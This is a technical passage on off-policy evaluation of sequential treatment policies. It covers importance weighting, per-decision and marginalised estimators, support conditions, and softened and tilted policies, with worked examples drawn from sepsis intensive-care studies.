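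*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known measurement of this loss on real data. It used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. The study divided each stay into four-hour intervals. In every interval, the doctors chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors. Each dose was sorted into one of five levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions. The states were 750 clusters of patient measurements. The reward was 0 until the last interval, and then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

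They split the patients at random 50 times. Each time, they learned a deterministic policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of those 3,855 patients had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients.

Few records match the learned policy, partly because it is unusual and partly because doctors vary their treatment. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the count for a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to the doctors as a deterministic policy can get. It matched only 167 of the 3,855 patients (4%), and those 167 stayed an average of 6 intervals.

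The matching stays are short because a short stay has fewer decisions where the logged action can differ from the policy's. With 70% agreement at each interval, a stay of three intervals matches 34% of the time and a stay of 20 intervals 0.08% of the time. The weights compensate for this on average, since a matching 20-interval stay has a weight of about 1,250 and a matching three-interval stay a weight of 2.9. But a test set of a few thousand patients may contain no matching long stays, in which case the weights cannot compensate.

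Gottesman and colleagues call the 25 patients the "effective sample size", but 25 is the number of non-zero weights. Kish's effective sample size can never exceed this count, so 25 is an upper limit on it for the sepsis data. As with single decisions, Kish's measure is smaller than the count when the non-zero weights are unequal, and the gap can widen with every step. Suppose states come up at random, and the target's action has a propensity of 0.9 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. Average agreement is still 70%, and about 970 of 100,000 trajectories match over 13 steps, but Kish's effective sample size is only about 320.

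With so few patients, the estimates were of little use. The estimators without self-normalisation gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The self-normalised ones gave more realistic values, but these varied too much from split to split to rank the policies reliably. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors under a self-normalised doubly robust estimator, but not under self-normalised weights without a model. The model clearly overestimated the learned policy's value, putting it at about 70. Given the average stay and the study's discount factor of 0.95, even a policy under which every patient survived would be worth only about 51.

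### Why "never treat" looked best

Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that never gave fluid or vasopressors. It appeared to be the best of the policies they tested when they used the self-normalised estimate without a model. The only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had left untreated throughout, and they were mostly at low risk.

Importance weights are supposed to correct for such differences, but an invented example shows why they can fail. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and that the chart records which. In each of five intervals, doctors withhold treatment from a mild patient with probability 0.9 and from a severe one with probability 0.1. Without treatment, 95% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe ones would survive. Under the doctors' care, 95% and 70% survive.

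| | Survival |
|---|---|
| Doctors, true value | 82.5% |
| "Never treat", true value | 67.5% |
| "Never treat", self-normalised estimate | about 95% |

About 295 of the mild patients go untreated for all five intervals. A severe patient goes untreated throughout with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so a log of this size will almost certainly contain no such patient. The self-normalised estimate is then the survival rate of the mild patients alone, so "never treat" appears to beat the doctors by 12.5 percentage points when it would actually do 15 points worse.

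The support condition holds in this example, and a long enough log would correct the estimate, but we would expect only one match in every 100,000 severe patients. In the log of 1,000, the average weight is about 0.5 instead of 1, as it would be if the doctors always treated the severe patients. Plain importance weighting gives a survival rate of about 47.5%, because it counts every missing patient as a death.

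Matsson and Johansson (2021) found the same result in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, which used data from the same hospital database to evaluate a published sepsis policy called the AI Clinician and a policy of giving no drugs. Under self-normalised weighting, both policies appeared better than the doctors, especially the no-drug policy. They tried several models of the doctors' propensities, from logistic regression to neural networks, and all but the logistic regression gave similar results, so a better propensity model is not enough. They identified severely ill patients whom doctors rarely leave untreated and who contribute little to the estimate for the no-drug policy. They also found types of patient for whom the AI Clinician recommended a combination of doses that the doctors never gave.

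Such gaps can cause errors in learning a policy as well as in evaluating it. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm favored minimal treatment, for which it had almost no data. Gottesman and colleagues advise always inspecting the distribution of the weights, and suggest evaluating policies that allow more than one action in a state.

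### Using the rewards before the first disagreement

Whole-trajectory weighting discards some data unnecessarily. If a trajectory agrees with the target for eight steps and then departs from it, its first eight rewards are still rewards that the target could have earned, because a later decision cannot affect an earlier reward. Per-decision importance weighting therefore multiplies each reward only by the one-step weights up to that point:

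V_PD = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t w_i,1:t r_i,t

Here w_i,1:t is the product of trajectory i's one-step weights from step 1 to step t. For a deterministic target, a trajectory contributes only the rewards before its first disagreement with the target. With 70% agreement at each of 13 steps, trajectories contribute an average of 2.3 of their 13 rewards, compared with 0.13 under whole-trajectory weighting. Most of the gain is in the early steps, since about 70% of trajectories contribute their first reward, 17% their fifth and 1% their last.

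The method assumes only that rewards don't depend on later actions, which is hard to dispute. But it couldn't help in the sepsis study, where the only reward came at the end. A reward at the last step is multiplied by the weights from every step, so only records that match the policy throughout contribute to the estimate.

Per-decision weighting can even increase the variance. In a two-step example, the logging policy agrees with the target half of the time at each step, and the target's actions earn rewards of +1 and then −1. Every matching trajectory has a total reward of 0, so the whole-trajectory estimate is always exactly right. Per-decision weighting gives 2 for a trajectory that agrees only at the first step, 2 − 4 = −2 for one that agrees at both, and 0 for the rest. The average is still 0, but the variance per trajectory is 2. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation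 via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) constructs other two-step examples and traces the effect to the covariance between the weighted rewards at different steps.

Per-decision weighting avoids exponential growth in variance over long horizons only in special cases. One sufficient condition in their paper is that the largest one-step weight times the discount factor is at most 1. With 70% agreement, the discount factor would have to be 0.7 or less, so a reward ten steps away would count for less than 3% of its value, which would be acceptable in few medical applications.

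### Dividing by the weights at each step

Self-normalisation carries over from single decisions in two forms. One divides the weighted total rewards by the sum of the whole-trajectory weights. The other normalises each step separately:

V_SNPD = Σ_t [ Σ_i w_i,1:t r_i,t / Σ_i w_i,1:t ]

Researchers still report both, for example in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which evaluates treatment policies for intensive care. For a deterministic target, the step-by-step form takes a weighted average of the rewards at step t over the trajectories whose actions have matched the target's up to that step.

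As with single decisions, self-normalisation usually lowers the variance but adds some bias, which here vanishes only as the number of matches grows. Using it amounts to assuming that the trajectories still in agreement, once weighted, represent those that have dropped out. This can fail badly in a log of ordinary size. In the "never treat" example, with 70% agreement at each of 13 steps, 38% of logs of 100 trajectories contain no match, which leaves the estimate undefined. According to Liu, Tang and colleagues, self-normalisation does not in general remove the exponential dependence on the horizon.

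### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Jiang and Xie give an example in which an exponentially large log is plainly unnecessary. There is only one state, every action returns to it, and the logging policy goes left or right with equal probability. Suppose the target policy always goes left for 13 steps. On average, only one trajectory in 8,192 matches it. But about half of all recorded steps show the reward for going left, and since the state never changes, the analyst needs only those steps. A log of 1,000 trajectories has about 6,500 of them and, most likely, no matching trajectory.

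The example is easy because it is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. How a trajectory reached a state then makes no difference to what follows. Marginalised importance weighting uses this by replacing the product of past weights with a ratio of state probabilities:

w_t = [d_π,t(s_t) / d_b,t(s_t)] × [π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)]

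Here d_π,t(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t under the target policy, and d_b,t(s) is the same probability under the logging policy. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that this weight is the average of the per-decision weights over all trajectories with the same state and action at step t.

Nobody has observed the target's states, so the analyst has to estimate their probabilities. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) do this one step at a time in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*. For a deterministic target, the procedure works as follows:

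1. Estimate the probability of each starting state from the log. The starting states are the same under both policies.
2. In each state, take the records in which the logging policy chose the target's action, and use their one-step weights to estimate the probabilities of the next states.
3. Combine these with the current state probabilities to get the target's state probabilities at the next step, and repeat to the end.
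4. Estimate the target's mean reward in each state from the same kind of records, weight it by the state's probability, and add up over states and steps.

A patient whose treatment differs from the target policy's choice at step 3 can still provide evidence at step 9. If treatments match the target 70% of the time at each step, about 9,100 of the 13,000 steps in 1,000 trajectories are usable, whereas the trajectories that match completely contain only about 126 steps. Xie and colleagues' bound on the mean squared error grows no faster than the cube of the horizon if the ratios stay bounded. Doubling the horizon from 13 to 26 steps therefore multiplies the bound by at most eight, compared with 103 for the average squared trajectory weight.

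This procedure needs states that recur often enough for their visits to be counted. Liu, Tang and colleagues instead search for a ratio function that makes the weighted visits to each state consistent with the weighted arrivals there, which also works when states are continuous. They illustrate the benefit with a ring of states, where the logging policy moves clockwise with some fixed probability and the target moves anticlockwise with the same probability. In the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and only a one-step weight remains.

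The improvement is reliable over long horizons but not over short ones. In one of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's two-step examples, the variance rises from 0.23 with whole-trajectory weights to 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state weights, even though the state ratios are known exactly.

The larger risk is that the recorded state leaves out something important. Marginalised weighting joins pieces of different patients' histories, and the result is meaningful only if patients in the same state are interchangeable. Fitted Q evaluation, which predicts future rewards with a model, usually relies on the same property. Making the state more detailed helps, but then fewer trajectories pass through each state. Xie and colleagues note that if the state is the whole history, no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general.

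A learned policy can depend heavily on how the states are defined. Using the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues clustered the patients into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

Jajoo (2026) proves in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* that hidden states can make off-policy evaluation exponentially hard again, even when the log covers every state and action well. In the construction, an agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. The target always continues, so its reward depends on which corridor the first move leads to, and the analyst does not know this. A logged trajectory that passes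 through a gate gives no evidence of where the first move led.

The logging policy in this example takes every action with probability at least 1/6, but its choices depend on its own past actions. With 24 steps, only about one trajectory in 22,000 never passes through a gate. For a 90% chance of success, the best possible estimator needs 43 trajectories with 4 steps and 143,982 with 24. If the log records one more variable, the corridor after the first move, four trajectories are enough at any horizon.

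### Support in the states that the target reaches

All of these methods use the one-step ratio π(a | s) / π_b(a | s), so they all need support. Suppose doctors never give the target's drug in some state that the target reaches at step 5. Whole-trajectory weighting loses every trajectory that is in that state at step 5, and per-decision weighting loses their rewards from step 5 onwards. Marginalised weighting may have plenty of records from the later states, because patients reach them by other routes. But no record shows which of those states the target's drug would lead to, so the analyst doesn't know how to weight them.

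As with single decisions, the condition applies only to what the target does. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) requires the logging policy to have a positive probability of visiting every state-action pair that the target visits within the horizon. Small gaps in coverage accumulate over a sequence: if the target has a 2% chance of taking an unsupported action at each step, 23% of its 13-step trajectories will include at least one.

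Recent theory has relaxed the requirement on states but not on actions. Many earlier guarantees assume that the state ratio is bounded, which often fails when the states themselves are unbounded. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue where the target always takes an action that brings in more customers and the logging policy takes it 10% of the time. The one-step weight is at most 10, but long queues are so much more common under the target that the state ratio is unbounded.

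They assume only that large ratios are rare. Under the logging policy, the probability that the state ratio exceeds y must fall at least as fast as 1/y^(1+δ), for some positive δ. Their estimator is doubly robust and caps the estimated state ratio at a level that rises with the length T of the log. If δ is above 1 and the estimates of the state ratio and future rewards are accurate enough, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, as it does with bounded ratios. If δ is below 1, the error falls more slowly, as T^(−2δ/(1+δ)). In simulations of the queue, the capped estimator had a lower error than the uncapped doubly robust estimator.

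Mehrabi and Wager also show where δ comes from. Let q be the lowest propensity of a deterministic target's action in any state, and suppose that the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/t_0) at each step. Their theorem then guarantees weak overlap with

δ = 1 / (t_0 × ln(1/q))

If t_0 is 2, the starting state's influence falls by about 40% per step, and the formula guarantees the fast rate only if q is above 0.61. With a propensity of 0.02, the guaranteed rate is so slow that halving the typical error could take a log about 450 times as long, compared with four times as long at the fast rate. No estimator can guarantee a faster rate for every process that meets these conditions. At a propensity of 0, the formula gives δ = 0 and no longer guarantees anything.

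## Softmax and other softened policies: what they gain and what they change

When few records match a deterministic target, analysts often evaluate a slightly random version of it instead. This softened policy moves some probability from the target's action to others, so records of those actions also get a positive weight. This estimates the softened policy's value, which may differ from the value of the policy intended for deployment.

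### Two ways to soften a policy

The simpler method leaves probability 1 − ε on the target's action a*(x) and divides the rest equally among the other actions. With k actions,

π_ε(a | x) = 1 − ε if a = a*(x), and ε / (k − 1) otherwise

This is an epsilon-soft policy. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes the method as common in medical applications and gives 0.01 as a typical value of ε.

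The other method is the softmax formula, which needs a score for every action. Q-learning already provides these scores, because it estimates the total future reward that follows each action. In SCOPE-RL, a software library for offline reinforcement learning, *scope_rl.policy.head.SoftmaxHead* converts a Q-learning policy into a softmax policy with a default temperature of 1. At a given temperature, the policy's randomness depends on the scale of the scores. With the true mean rewards of A, B and C as scores (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6), a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. If the scores ran from −100 to 100, as in the sepsis study, a 10-point advantage would make one action about 22,000 times as likely as another.

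Some papers use the inverse temperature β = 1/τ. In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023), for example, the policy becomes deterministic as β grows.

An epsilon-soft policy gives the second-best action and the worst one the same probability, while a softmax policy gives higher-scoring actions more probability. The two coincide if the target's action has a score of 1 and every other action has a score of 0. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) build many of their test policies this way in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*. With ten actions, a temperature of 0.3 is then equivalent to ε = 0.24, and 0.5 to ε = 0.55.

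(A softmax policy can also collect the data, in which case IPS is unbiased for any target, as Douglas and colleagues point out. For continuous actions, kernel smoothing plays a role similar to softening.)

### "Always C", softened

Suppose an analyst replaces "always C" with a softmax policy over A, B and C, using the true mean rewards as scores and a temperature of 0.2. The policy takes A with probability 0.19, B with 0.31 and C with 0.51. The number of records with positive weights rises from about 20 to all 1,000. The effective sample size rises from 20 to 76, and the standard error of IPS falls from 0.17 to 0.087. But the softmax policy's true value is 0.532, compared with 0.6 for "always C".

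The standard error falls by half because the policy takes C only half of the time. In a single situation, the IPS estimate for a stochastic policy is exactly a weighted average of the IPS estimates for the deterministic ones:

V_IPS(softmax) = 0.19 × V_IPS(always A) + 0.31 × V_IPS(always B) + 0.51 × V_IPS(always C)

Softening adds no information about C, so the last term is the same noisy estimate as before, multiplied by 0.51. Nearly all of the error comes from this term because the estimates for A and B are precise.

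A higher temperature strengthens this effect. The last column of the table gives each estimate's root-mean-square error as an estimate of the value of "always C", counting the difference between the two policies' values as bias.

| Target, with 1,000 records | True value | Effective sample size | Standard error | Error as an estimate of "always C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.600 | 20 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
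| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.558 | 45 | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 0.532 | 76 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.513 | 117 | 0.069 | 0.111 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.500 | 164 | 0.058 | 0.116 |

At 1,000 records, every softened policy in the table gives a better estimate of "always C" than the direct estimate does. This advantage disappears as the log grows, because the standard error shrinks while the difference in value stays the same. For τ = 0.2, the two mean squared errors are equal when

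29.64 / n = 7.60 / n + 0.068²

or at about 4,800 records. With 10,000 records, the direct estimate has a typical error of 0.054 and the softened one 0.073.

Self-normalised IPS weakens the case for softening below 4,800 records. At 1,000 records, it gives "always C" a standard error of about 0.11, which matches the lowest error in the table without changing the target. If the analyst self-normalises both estimates, softening still helps, but only up to about 1,900 records.

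The advantage also depends on the rewards. A and B earn nearly as much as C, so mixing them in lowers the policy's value only slightly. Guessing 0.5 without using the log would give an error of only 0.1, which is smaller than any error in the table. If C's mean reward were 0.9 and the scores were unchanged, the softmax policy at τ = 0.2 would be worth 0.216 less than "always C", and the direct estimate would be better with about 700 or more records. The analyst can't tell which case applies without knowing C's mean reward, which the evaluation is meant to estimate.

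Epsilon-softening with the usual ε = 0.01, shared between A and B, changes almost nothing here. All 1,000 records again have positive weights, but each record of C has a weight of 49.5 and the others have weights below 0.02, so the effective sample size is 20.4 and the standard error is 0.170. Even with ε = 0.1, the effective sample size is only 25. The number of non-zero weights is therefore a poor measure of how much softening has helped.

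### Softening cannot supply missing support

Softening the target policy cannot make up for the absence of D from the log. If an analyst softens "always D" with ε = 0.01, sharing the 0.01 equally among A, B and C, IPS gives about 0.005 instead of 0. Self-normalised IPS, which was undefined, now gives the unweighted average of the other three actions' mean rewards, which is 0.5. This matches D's true mean reward in the example only by coincidence, since the estimate would be 0.5 even if D always failed.

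The effective sample size is no help in detecting the problem. It is 164, eight times the figure for "always C", because it depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, and the weights for A, B and C are 0.01 times those of a uniform choice among them. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is about 0.01 instead of 1.

Softening can also put probability on actions that the log doesn't cover. The log fully supports "always C", but a softmax over all four actions at τ = 0.2, again with true mean rewards as scores, puts 23.5% of its probability on D, which the logging policy never takes. The softmax policy's true value is 0.5245, but the expected IPS estimate is 0.407 because IPS counts D's contribution as 0. Self-normalised IPS approaches 0.532, the value of the softmax policy without D. An analyst who knows that D is never logged can easily avoid the error by leaving it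 out of the softmax.

In a hospital database, nobody has a list of the treatments that doctors would never give in each state. An epsilon-soft policy over the 25 sepsis treatments gives every treatment some probability, including any that doctors never use. If doctors never use 10 of the 24 alternatives in a typical state, then at ε = 0.1 the softened policy has about a 4% chance of choosing an unsupported action at each step and a 42% chance of choosing at least one over 13 steps. At ε = 0.01, the chance over 13 steps is 5%.

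Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a version that avoids this. They mix the deterministic policy with an estimate of the logging policy:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − ε) × 1[a = a*(s)] + ε × π_b(a | s)

The bracket is 1 for the target's action and 0 for the others. Softening adds no probability to a treatment that doctors never give, and any recorded action that differs from the target's has a one-step weight of exactly ε. Softening leaves most of the probability on the original policy's choices, so those choices still have to be treatments that doctors sometimes give.

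The same ε has a different effect in the two formulas. If doctors take the recommended treatment 70% of the time, mixing with ε = 0.1 gives it a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.90 under equal sharing.

### Softening over a sequence of decisions

A deterministic target gives a trajectory zero weight after a single disagreement with the logged actions. If the target is softened, a disagreement only reduces the weight, so a patient whose doctors' actions matched the target's at 12 of 13 steps can still contribute to the estimate. This is the main reason for softening policies in medical studies, where the reward often comes only at the end.

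The table assumes 13 steps, the average length of stay in the study by Gottesman and colleagues. It also assumes that doctors agree with the target 70% of the time and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining treatments.

| ε | Probability of following the original throughout | Effective sample size per 1,000 trajectories | Largest possible difference in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.7 | 0 |
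| 0.01 | 0.88 | 12.5 | 12 points |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 34 | 49 points |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 104 | 75 points |

At ε = 0.1 the effective sample size is more than ten times as large, but the estimate is for a policy that departs from the original in three out of four trajectories.

The last column comes from a simple argument. Imagine treating the same patient under both policies, with the same luck. The outcomes can differ only if the softened policy departs from the original at least once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^H over H steps. The difference between the two values is therefore at most

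|V(π_ε) − V(π)| ≤ (G_max − G_min) × [1 − (1 − ε)^H]

where G_max and G_min are the highest and lowest possible total rewards. For survival the range is 1. For a single decision the bound reduces to ε times the range of rewards.

The actual difference is usually much smaller. At ε = 0.1, the softened policy departs from the original 1.3 times per trajectory on average. If each departure lowered survival by one percentage point, the difference would be 1.3 points, not 75. But a wrong dose can matter far more in some states than in others, and the log may have few records for estimating these effects.

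There is also a limit on how much softening can help. In a trajectory that matches the target throughout, the softened weight is (1 − ε)^H times the original one. Those trajectories alone keep the average squared weight at no less than (1 − ε)^(2H) times its original value. In a long log that supports the original policy, the effective sample size therefore rises by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ε)^(2H)

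whatever the doctors did. Over 13 steps the limit is 1.3 for ε = 0.01 and 15.5 for ε = 0.1. To guarantee that the two policies' survival rates differ by no more than one percentage point, ε would have to be below 0.0008, and the effective sample size could then rise by only 2%. A large gain in precision always requires a policy that often departs from the original.

In a short log, the benefit can appear larger than this. If no logged trajectory matches the original policy at every step, self-normalised weighting gives no estimate for that policy. It still gives an ordinary-looking estimate for the softened policy, calculated entirely from trajectories that departed from the original at least once.

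### Does the softened estimate still pick good policies?

Tang and Wiens say that the softened policy's value is "usually sufficiently close" to the original's. In their 2021 study, they tested whether softened estimates can help choose among policies, which is a slightly different question. They used a simulator of sepsis patients in which the true value of each policy could be calculated. Each patient had a diabetes indicator and four vital signs. The eight actions were the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, including no treatment. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death.

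The logging policy chose uniformly at random among the eight actions. In each of 10 runs, Tang and Wiens trained 96 candidate policies on 10,000 simulated episodes by varying the design and training of a neural network. They then ranked the candidates using another 10,000 episodes and compared this ranking with the true ranking. They self-normalised their importance-weighted estimates and set ε to 0.01.

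| Method | Rank correlation with the true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Self-normalised importance weighting, softened | 0.74 |
| Simulation in a fitted model of the patients | 0.66 |
| Self-normalised doubly robust, with fitted Q evaluation | 0.64 |

The softened estimates were inaccurate. Even for policies whose true value was positive, they covered almost the whole range from −1 to 1. They separated policies with positive values from those with negative ones fairly well, which explains the correlation of 0.74. Tang and Wiens suggest using them as a quick first filter, where importance weighting reduces the 96 candidates to 24 and the slower fitted Q evaluation chooses among those. This did about as well as fitted Q evaluation on all 96, and sometimes better.

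They also varied ε and measured the regret, which is how much worse the selected policy was than the best candidate. Regret was lowest at ε = 0.1 and varied slightly more between runs at smaller and larger values. In a second test, on deciding when to stop training a policy, a low ε did best for patients described by continuous features. With discrete states, the regret stayed below 0.1 for every ε they tried.

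The first result makes sense because very few logged episodes match any target policy at every step. With eight equally likely actions, only about one in 33,000 five-step episodes matches a deterministic policy throughout. Each mismatch divides an episode's weight by 693 at ε = 0.01 and by 63 at ε = 0.1, so many more episodes contribute meaningfully to the estimate at the larger value.

These results are encouraging for ranking policies, but the simulation favoured softening because the uniformly random logging policy supported every action in every state. Softening therefore could not move probability to unsupported actions. Tang and Wiens also tried logs from a near-optimal policy that explored 10% of the time, and regret was generally slightly higher. Unlike doctors, that policy still gave every action some probability.

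Later studies have used softening without testing it in the same way. Sun and Tang used data from real patients to compare sepsis policies that act every 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours. They kept ε at 0.1 throughout, so their results cannot show what effect a different ε would have had. A fixed ε also changes the policies by different amounts, because a softened policy that acts more often has more chances to depart from the original policy's recommendations. Suppose doctors took the recommended treatment 70% of the time at every step size. Over 80 hours, the length of the longest trajectories in the study, the softened policy would follow the original at every step with probability 0.74 when acting every 8 hours, but only 0.09 when acting every hour.

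### When softening preserves the ranking

There is a good argument for softening if the aim is only to rank policies. For single decisions, equal sharing with the same ε changes every candidate's value by the same formula:

V(π_ε) = [1 − ε × k / (k − 1)] × V(π) + [ε / (k − 1)] × E_x [ Σ_a μ(x, a) ]

The last term is the same for every candidate, and the first bracket is positive as long as the target's action remains the most likely. Softening therefore shrinks the differences between candidates without changing their true order. For example, with ε = 0.1 and actions A, B and C, the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.415, 0.5 and 0.585.

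This does not hold for softmax policies, whose probabilities depend on each candidate's own scores. Suppose one model gives A, B and C scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 4, 5 and 6. Both recommend C, so their deterministic policies are identical. But at τ = 0.2, the first model's softmax policy is worth 0.532 and the second's is worth 0.599. A model can therefore rank higher in a comparison of softmax policies because its scores are larger.

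Equal sharing can also change how policies rank over a sequence of decisions, because some treatment plans tolerate mistakes better than others. Suppose a demanding plan saves every patient if doctors follow it for 13 steps and none if they depart from it once, while a forgiving plan saves 85% regardless. The demanding plan is better, and its softened version still ranks first with ε = 0.01, when it saves 88%. With ε = 0.1, it saves only 25% and ranks second. Real plans are unlikely to be this extreme, but an analyst who finds that the ranking changes between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 has reason to suspect that the choice of ε is deciding the result.

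### Deploying the stochastic policy itself

A team can avoid the mismatch by deploying the stochastic policy it evaluated. The difference in value is then a real loss of reward rather than an error in the estimate. In the running example, deploying the softmax policy at τ = 0.2 yields 0.068 less reward per decision than "always C". The team may accept this loss in return for a more precise estimate, or it may want a stochastic policy for other reasons. Shirali and colleagues, for instance, use softmax policies during training because earlier work found that doing so leads to better policies in deep Q-learning.

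In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses, and read off the probability it gives each combination. At every decision, the system draws N candidates from this distribution and recommends the one ranked highest by a separate model trained on patients' outcomes. Pei and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of each final recommendation, so the importance weights reflect the full policy, including the ranking step.

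The number of candidates, N, limits how far the policy can move from imitating the doctors. The system can recommend a treatment only if it is among the N draws, so the policy's probability of recommending it is at most N times the language model's. If the language model reproduced the doctors' probabilities exactly, no one-step weight could exceed N. On held-out patients, a doubly robust estimate put the policy's value 0.214 above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fewer weights had to be clipped than for a policy that took the treatment with the highest predicted value.

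Pei and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is still not guaranteed. A language model that imitates doctors imperfectly can give some probability to a treatment they never use in a given state, and the ranking model may then prefer that treatment.

People may not carry out a stochastic policy as specified. Software can draw a recommendation at random as easily as it can take the best one, but a doctor who sees probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 for three treatments will probably choose the first every time. The doctor is then following the deterministic policy, so the estimate for the stochastic policy again describes a policy that is not in use.

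### Policies defined as changes to the logging policy

Softening starts from the target and moves some way towards the log. Tilting starts from the logging policy and moves some way towards the actions that look better. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a tilted policy by multiplying each logging probability by a positive factor u(a) and rescaling:

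π_tilt(a | x) = u(a) π_b(a | x) / Σ_a' u(a') π_b(a' | x)

A tilted policy multiplies each action's logging propensity by a factor u(a) and renormalizes. An action with zero propensity keeps a probability of zero, so the log covers every action the policy can take. The importance weight is u(a) divided by the average factor in that situation, so it cannot exceed the largest factor divided by the smallest. The analyst chooses the factors and can therefore limit the weights before looking at the data.

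In the running example, let u(a) = exp(μ(a) / 0.2), which uses the same scores and temperature as the softmax policy above. The tilted policy takes A with probability 0.58, B with 0.38 and C with 0.04, and never takes D. Its largest weight is 2.2, compared with 25 for the softmax policy and 50 for "always C".

The next table shows how much each policy would gain over the logging policy, whose value is 0.432. The analyst can estimate this gain from the same 1,000 records by averaging (w_i − 1) × r_i.

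| Policy | True value | Effective sample size | True gain | Standard error of the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.600 | 20 | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| Softmax over A, B and C, τ = 0.2 | 0.532 | 76 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| Tilted, same scores and τ | 0.447 | 919 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

The tilted policy offers by far the smallest improvement, but it is the only one whose gain is more than twice its standard error. A company that needs evidence before changing anything could justify only the tilted policy from this log. But it would give up most of the available reward, because a policy that stays close to the log rarely takes actions that are rare in the log, however good they are.

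Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, developed the best-known version, for decisions between treating and not treating. It multiplies each patient's odds of treatment by a constant δ. If the current probability of treatment is p, the new one is

δp / (δp + 1 − p)

With δ = 1.5, a patient's chance of treatment rises from 25% to 33%, from 50% to 60%, or from 5% to 7.3%. A patient who was certain to be treated, or certain not to be, is unaffected. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, contrast this with the usual comparison between treating everybody and treating nobody, which requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. That requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of decisions grows. Kennedy calculates that a simple randomised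 trial with ten yes-or-no treatment decisions would need nearly 12,000 patients to keep the chance that some sequence of treatments never occurs below 1%.

In the earlier "never treat" example, a severely ill patient who went untreated for all five intervals had a weight of 100,000. If the analyst instead evaluates a policy that halves the odds of treatment, a severe patient is treated with probability 0.82 instead of 0.9 in each interval, and the largest possible weight over the five intervals is about 20. The analyst can use the log to estimate what would happen if doctors treated somewhat less, but that is not an estimate for "never treat". Kennedy accepts this limit, calling incremental effects "more descriptive than prescriptive".

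As δ grows, Kennedy's policy approaches treating everyone who had any chance of treatment. If every patient had some chance, the limit is the deterministic policy of treating everyone, and the large weights return. An analyst can increase δ gradually and see where the estimate becomes too imprecise to use.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes a related approach, keeping only the doctors' most common treatments in each situation. The number of treatments kept ranges from one, which gives a deterministic policy, to eight, which gives the doctors' own policy for rheumatoid arthritis. The deterministic policy had a better average estimate than the doctors' policy for both arthritis and sepsis. In the running example, keeping only the most common action would give "always A", which has an effective sample size of 700 but the lowest value of any policy.

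Kallus and Uehara argue that people are more likely to follow policies that stay close to their current behaviour. For example, an elderly person who already exercises may agree to add a few minutes a week, but not to do an arbitrary amount unrelated to their current routine. Advice to add a few minutes is a modified treatment policy, which changes the action the person would otherwise have taken. Unlike a tilted policy, it can lead to actions outside the log's support, so the change has to be modest.

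A tilted policy is defined in terms of the logging policy, so when the propensities are unknown, an error in estimating them changes the policy under evaluation as well as the weights. An accurate reward model cannot correct this. Kallus and Uehara's estimator for tilted policies therefore always needs a consistent estimate of the logging policy and a good estimate of either the future rewards or the state ratios. For modified treatment policies, good estimates of the future rewards are enough.

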